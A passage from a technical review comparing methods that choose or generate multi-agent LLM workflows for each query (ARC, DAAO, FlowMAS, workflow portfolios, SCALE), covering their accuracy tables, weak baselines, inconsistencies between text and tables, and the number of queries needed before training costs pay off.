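5 × (1 if correct) − 0.02 × calls − 0.03 × share of the token limit used + tool bonus

(The paper prints a plus sign before the token term, but its appendix calls the term a penalty.) The tool bonus exists because ARC can provide a tool that the model then doesn't use. These weights penalize calls very lightly. Going from one call to seven adds a penalty of 0.12, which a 2.4-point rise in accuracy would offset. ARC's choices therefore suit a developer who cares mainly about accuracy.

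After at least 4,000 training attempts per dataset, Taparia and colleagues trained the two networks to imitate the correct attempts with the highest rewards, about the top 30%.

### ARC's results and its baseline

The table gives accuracy with Qwen 2.5 7B on five datasets, including DROP (reading with calculation) and MedQA (medical exam questions).

| Method | GSM8K | DROP | MedQA | HotpotQA | GAIA |
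|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with tools, limited budget | 37.8% | 36.4% | 49.1% | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| AFlow, one workflow per task | 86.5% | 56.2% | 60.3% | 30.3% | 1.0% |
| GEPA, one optimised prompt per task | 83.6% | 39.3% | 87.1% | 27.4% | 4.0% |
| ARC | 88.6% | 63.9% | 64.6% | 34.1% | 6.0% |

On simulated airline customer service, ARC raised the success rate from 9% to 18%, and the share of tasks that succeeded in all three attempts from 1.5% to 6.5%. Asking the language model itself to choose the configuration hardly helped; that approach scored 38.3% on GSM8K.

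Taparia and colleagues measured their headline gain of 31.3 points on the first three datasets against the suspiciously weak baseline in the first row. They limited this baseline to the largest token budget that ARC could use and did not let it call tools repeatedly. Qwen's technical report gives about 92% on GSM8K for the same model, which is higher than ARC's score. In *FlowMAS* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored 73.7% with one plain call. The baseline for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the other model in the ARC tests, scored 10.0% on MedQA, where guessing would get at least 20%. Cut-off answers or the wrong output format probably explain part of the low baseline scores.

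AFlow is a better baseline for judging whether choosing separately for each query helps. ARC beats it by an average of 4.6 points on the five datasets. The lead is 7.7 points on DROP but only 2.1 on GSM8K, which could be due to chance. Both did poorly on GAIA, where ARC solved six of 100 tasks and AFlow solved one. Better instructions helped far more than a better choice of pattern on MedQA, where GEPA beat ARC by more than 22 points with a fixed prompt that contained about 1,100 tokens of medical guidance.

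Some figures in the text differ from those in the tables. Greedy search, a simple alternative to ARC, scores 36.0% on GSM8K in the text but 78.2% in the table. ARC's MedQA score is 58.4% in the text and 64.6% in the table, apparently because the text uses the score from before the final imitation stage. The text also says that this stage adds 1 to 3 points, but it added 6.2 on MedQA.

### Whether ARC adapts to the query

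Taparia and colleagues report ARC's choices by dataset, so the results do not establish that it matches patterns to individual queries. Late in training, ARC mostly used the evaluator-optimizer loop on GSM8K and orchestrator-workers on HotpotQA. A developer could also do this by assigning one fixed pattern to each dataset.

ARC used all nine patterns on each of three datasets. Entropy measures this variety and is zero if ARC always makes the same choice. On MedQA, the entropy was 2.95 bits before the imitation stage, compared with 3.17 bits for picking among nine patterns uniformly at random. Entropy this high could come from choosing well for each query or from having hardly any preference among the patterns. A better test would be to shuffle ARC's choices among the queries in a dataset. If accuracy stayed the same, matching patterns to individual queries would not be helping.

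The error analysis has a similar limitation. It attributes fewer than 10% of errors to a bad configuration, but it identifies such errors with rules, such as whether ARC used direct answering for a question longer than 100 words. It does not check whether another pattern would have produced the correct answer.

A policy trained on one dataset usually did worse on another. The policy trained on GSM8K scored 63.0% on DROP, almost as much as the one trained on DROP, but the policy trained on DROP scored only 76.0% on GSM8K, compared with 88.6% for the one trained on GSM8K. Moving from HotpotQA to GAIA, which needs different tools, cut the score from 6.0% to 2.0%. A policy trained with the 7B model also ran on the 32B and 72B versions, and accuracy rose with size. Larger models would probably do better with any policy, so this is weak evidence that the policy's choices transfer to them.

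### More steps for harder queries

ARC has to learn from scratch which queries need more work. Su, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Aware Agentic Orchestration for Query-Specific Multi-Agent Workflows*, estimate this directly. Their system, DAAO, gives each query a difficulty d between 0 and 1 and sets the number of layers in the workflow to

layers = d × 5, rounded up

DAAO gives one layer to a query with a difficulty of 0.15 and four layers to one with a difficulty of 0.7. Each layer contains one or more operations, such as chain-of-thought, debate or a vote, and DAAO picks one of four language models for each operation. The queries don't need difficulty labels because, during training, a success lowers the predicted difficulty and a failure raises it.

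On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, DAAO scored 55.4% and AFlow 51.8%. DAAO also cost about a sixth as much to run. Part of its advantage comes from using several models, while AFlow used only GPT-4o mini. Su and colleagues tested the parts separately:

| Version | Accuracy on MATH | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 55.4% | $0.55 |
| Without the difficulty estimate | 52.2% | $0.88 |
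| With one fixed model | 53.2% | $0.79 |
| Without a penalty for cost | 55.4% | $1.00 |

The difficulty estimate improved accuracy by about three points and cut the cost by more than a third. This is better evidence than ARC's results for adapting to each query, because the comparison removes only the difficulty estimate. Without the penalty (last row), the system cost almost twice as much to run for the same accuracy.

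### Generating a new workflow for each query

FlowMAS builds a workflow by adding and connecting blocks one at a time, rather than choosing a complete workflow from a list. It is trained to generate each workflow with a probability proportional to its reward, so a workflow that earns twice the reward of another should be generated twice as often. This keeps FlowMAS exploring instead of always using the best workflow found so far. It also receives rewards for unfinished workflows if they are unusual, or if their blocks contribute different information that is relevant to the correct answer.

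The table shows average scores on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and reading.

| Model | One plain call | AFlow | FlowMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.5 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.5 | 77.3 | 81.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79.1 | 84.5 | 86.9 |

FlowMAS beat a plain call by 14 points with the weakest model and by 8 points with the strongest. It beat AFlow by 2 to 4 points.

FlowMAS had a larger lead on a mixture of tasks. Wang, Liang and colleagues trained it on ten of the 23 kinds of reasoning problem in BIG-Bench Hard and tested it on both familiar and new kinds. With GPT-4o mini, it scored 85.0% and AFlow scored 75.7%. A single workflow works less well when the queries have little in common. A developer who can recognise the kinds of query might close part of this gap by using one fixed workflow for each kind.

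More options can lower accuracy. When the researchers doubled the number of blocks from 10 to 20 by adding irrelevant ones, such as a storyteller for programming problems, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.6% for FlowMAS and from 65.1% to 58.8% for AFlow. A developer should therefore remove patterns that rarely suit the task before training a router to choose among the rest.

### Running several workflows and selecting afterwards

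If it is hard to predict which workflow will succeed, the code can run several and let a selector, such as a judging model, choose among their answers. Abdolmaleki, Jasin and Wang (2026), in *Designing Agentic AI Workflow Portfolios under Imperfect Selection and Compute Cost*, study which workflows to include when the selector makes mistakes. If r of k answers are right, they estimate the chance that the selector picks a right one as

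λr / (λr + k − r)

Here λ measures how much more likely the selector is to choose a given right answer than a given wrong one. A λ of 1 means it chooses at random. In a test on customer-service conversations, λ was about 3 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With two right answers out of six, a selector with that λ chooses a right one 60% of the time. Adding a seventh workflow that gives a wrong answer reduces this to 55%, so an additional workflow can lower accuracy as well as raise the cost.

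The strength of the selector also limits what any portfolio can achieve, however many workflows the developer has. If the best single workflow has accuracy a, no portfolio can exceed

λa / (1 + (λ − 1)a)

With λ = 3 and a = 43.6%, the limit is 70%. The test had 96 possible labels per conversation, and the results on 800 new conversations were well below that limit.

| Portfolio | Accuracy | At least one answer right | Cost per conversation, with selector |
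|---|---|---|---|
| Best single workflow | 43.6% | 43.6% | $0.001 |
| Six runs of the original workflows | 46.8% | 59.5% | $0.012 |
| Four runs, two of them of a new workflow | 50.3% | 58.3% | $0.012 |

In the six-run portfolio, the selector missed many right answers. Picking at random would have scored 40.5%, and the selector achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over that. The new workflow helped by making right answers more common among the candidates. It used GPT-4o mini, while the original workflows used open models with three to eight billion parameters, so the better model may explain part of the gain. The final portfolio cost about 16 cents for each additional correct answer compared with the best single workflow.

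On HotpotQA, a single run of a newly generated workflow raised accuracy from 30.3% to 54.9%, and two runs raised it to 55.3%, so variety had little to do with the improvement. In another customer-service test, combining existing workflows raised accuracy from 85.3% to 92.8%, and searching for new ones did not raise it further.

### When one workflow is enough

In *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) question whether a separate workflow for each query is worthwhile. They compared AFlow with ScoreFlow, which generates a workflow for each query. They also counted how many queries at least one of AFlow's five best workflows answered correctly.

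| Dataset | AFlow's best workflow | ScoreFlow | At least one of AFlow's top five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 90.3 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| HumanEval | 99.2 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| GSM8K | 96.6 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
| MATH | 82.9 | 84.4 | 87.0 |

AFlow's best workflow was within 1.5 points of ScoreFlow on three datasets and slightly ahead on the fourth. This is good evidence that generating a workflow for each query adds little when the queries are similar.

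The last column is less convincing. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude from it that a small pool of workflows can replace query-level generation, but that would require a perfect selector. On MATH, the five workflows averaged 79.8%. A selector that captured a third of the possible improvement, as in the customer-service test, would reach about 82%, slightly below the best single workflow. On GSM8K, even a perfect selector would score slightly below ScoreFlow.

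They also found that AFlow's token use kept growing with every round of search, while accuracy on the test queries quickly levelled off. The five best workflows had very similar scores, so running every candidate on the whole validation set did little to distinguish them.

Their alternative, SCALE, runs AFlow normally for a few rounds. After that, the model that designs the workflows predicts each new one's score, and the code corrects the prediction by running the workflow on 1% to 3% of the validation queries. This cut token use by 54% to 83% and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points. The predictions alone had almost no correlation with the true scores (0.05), but combining them with the small test runs raised the correlation to 0.52.

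### How many queries repay the search

A search or a training run pays for itself after

one-off cost / (value of the extra accuracy per query − extra running cost per query)

queries. If the second term is larger than the first, it never does. The table applies this to the published costs. It assumes that the accuracy gains would hold on later queries.

| Investment | Alternative | If a correct answer is worth $0.10 | If it is worth $1 |
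|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow search on MATH, $22.50 | One call to GPT-4o mini | About 10,000 queries | 430 |
| DAAO training on MATH, $2.34 | One call to Gemini 1.5 Flash | 340 | 32 |
| DAAO training on MATH, $2.34 | A workflow AFlow has already found | 370 | 61 |
| ScoreFlow instead of AFlow on GSM8K, 17 million more tokens | AFlow's workflow | 28,000 | 2,800 |

Even ignoring accuracy, DAAO costs enough less to run than AFlow's workflow to recover its training cost after about 830 queries. FlowMAS reports an even larger saving on HumanEval, where AFlow used 15 times as many tokens to run, so FlowMAS would recover its training cost within a few problems. However, that AFlow workflow seems to have used around 100,000 tokens per problem, which is a lot for short Python functions, and a developer with a leaner workflow would save much less. The ScoreFlow row uses a price of $2 per million tokens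 and treats the difference as a one-off cost, although ScoreFlow also has to generate a workflow for every new query.

These figures leave out the cost of labelling examples. Su and colleagues trained DAAO on about 120 MATH problems with known answers. At two minutes each and the average American wage, labelling them would cost about $140, far more than the tokens for either system. The developer may also have to repeat the work when the models change, though DAAO's accuracy on MATH rose slightly when Su and colleagues added DeepSeek-V3 to its models.

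The router in the earlier example takes longer to recover its training cost because its advantage over the best fixed pattern is small. Suppose a correct answer is worth 50 units and the router costs 0.5 units per query. Always voting then gives a net value of 37.5 units per query, and the router gives 38.04. Running both patterns on 1,000 queries to train the router would cost 6,000 units, which the developer would recover after about 11,000 queries.

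A shop with 50 queries a day would need more than seven months to reach that number. If the cost of a given score keeps falling 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimated, it would by then be less than a quarter of what it was when the shop trained the router.
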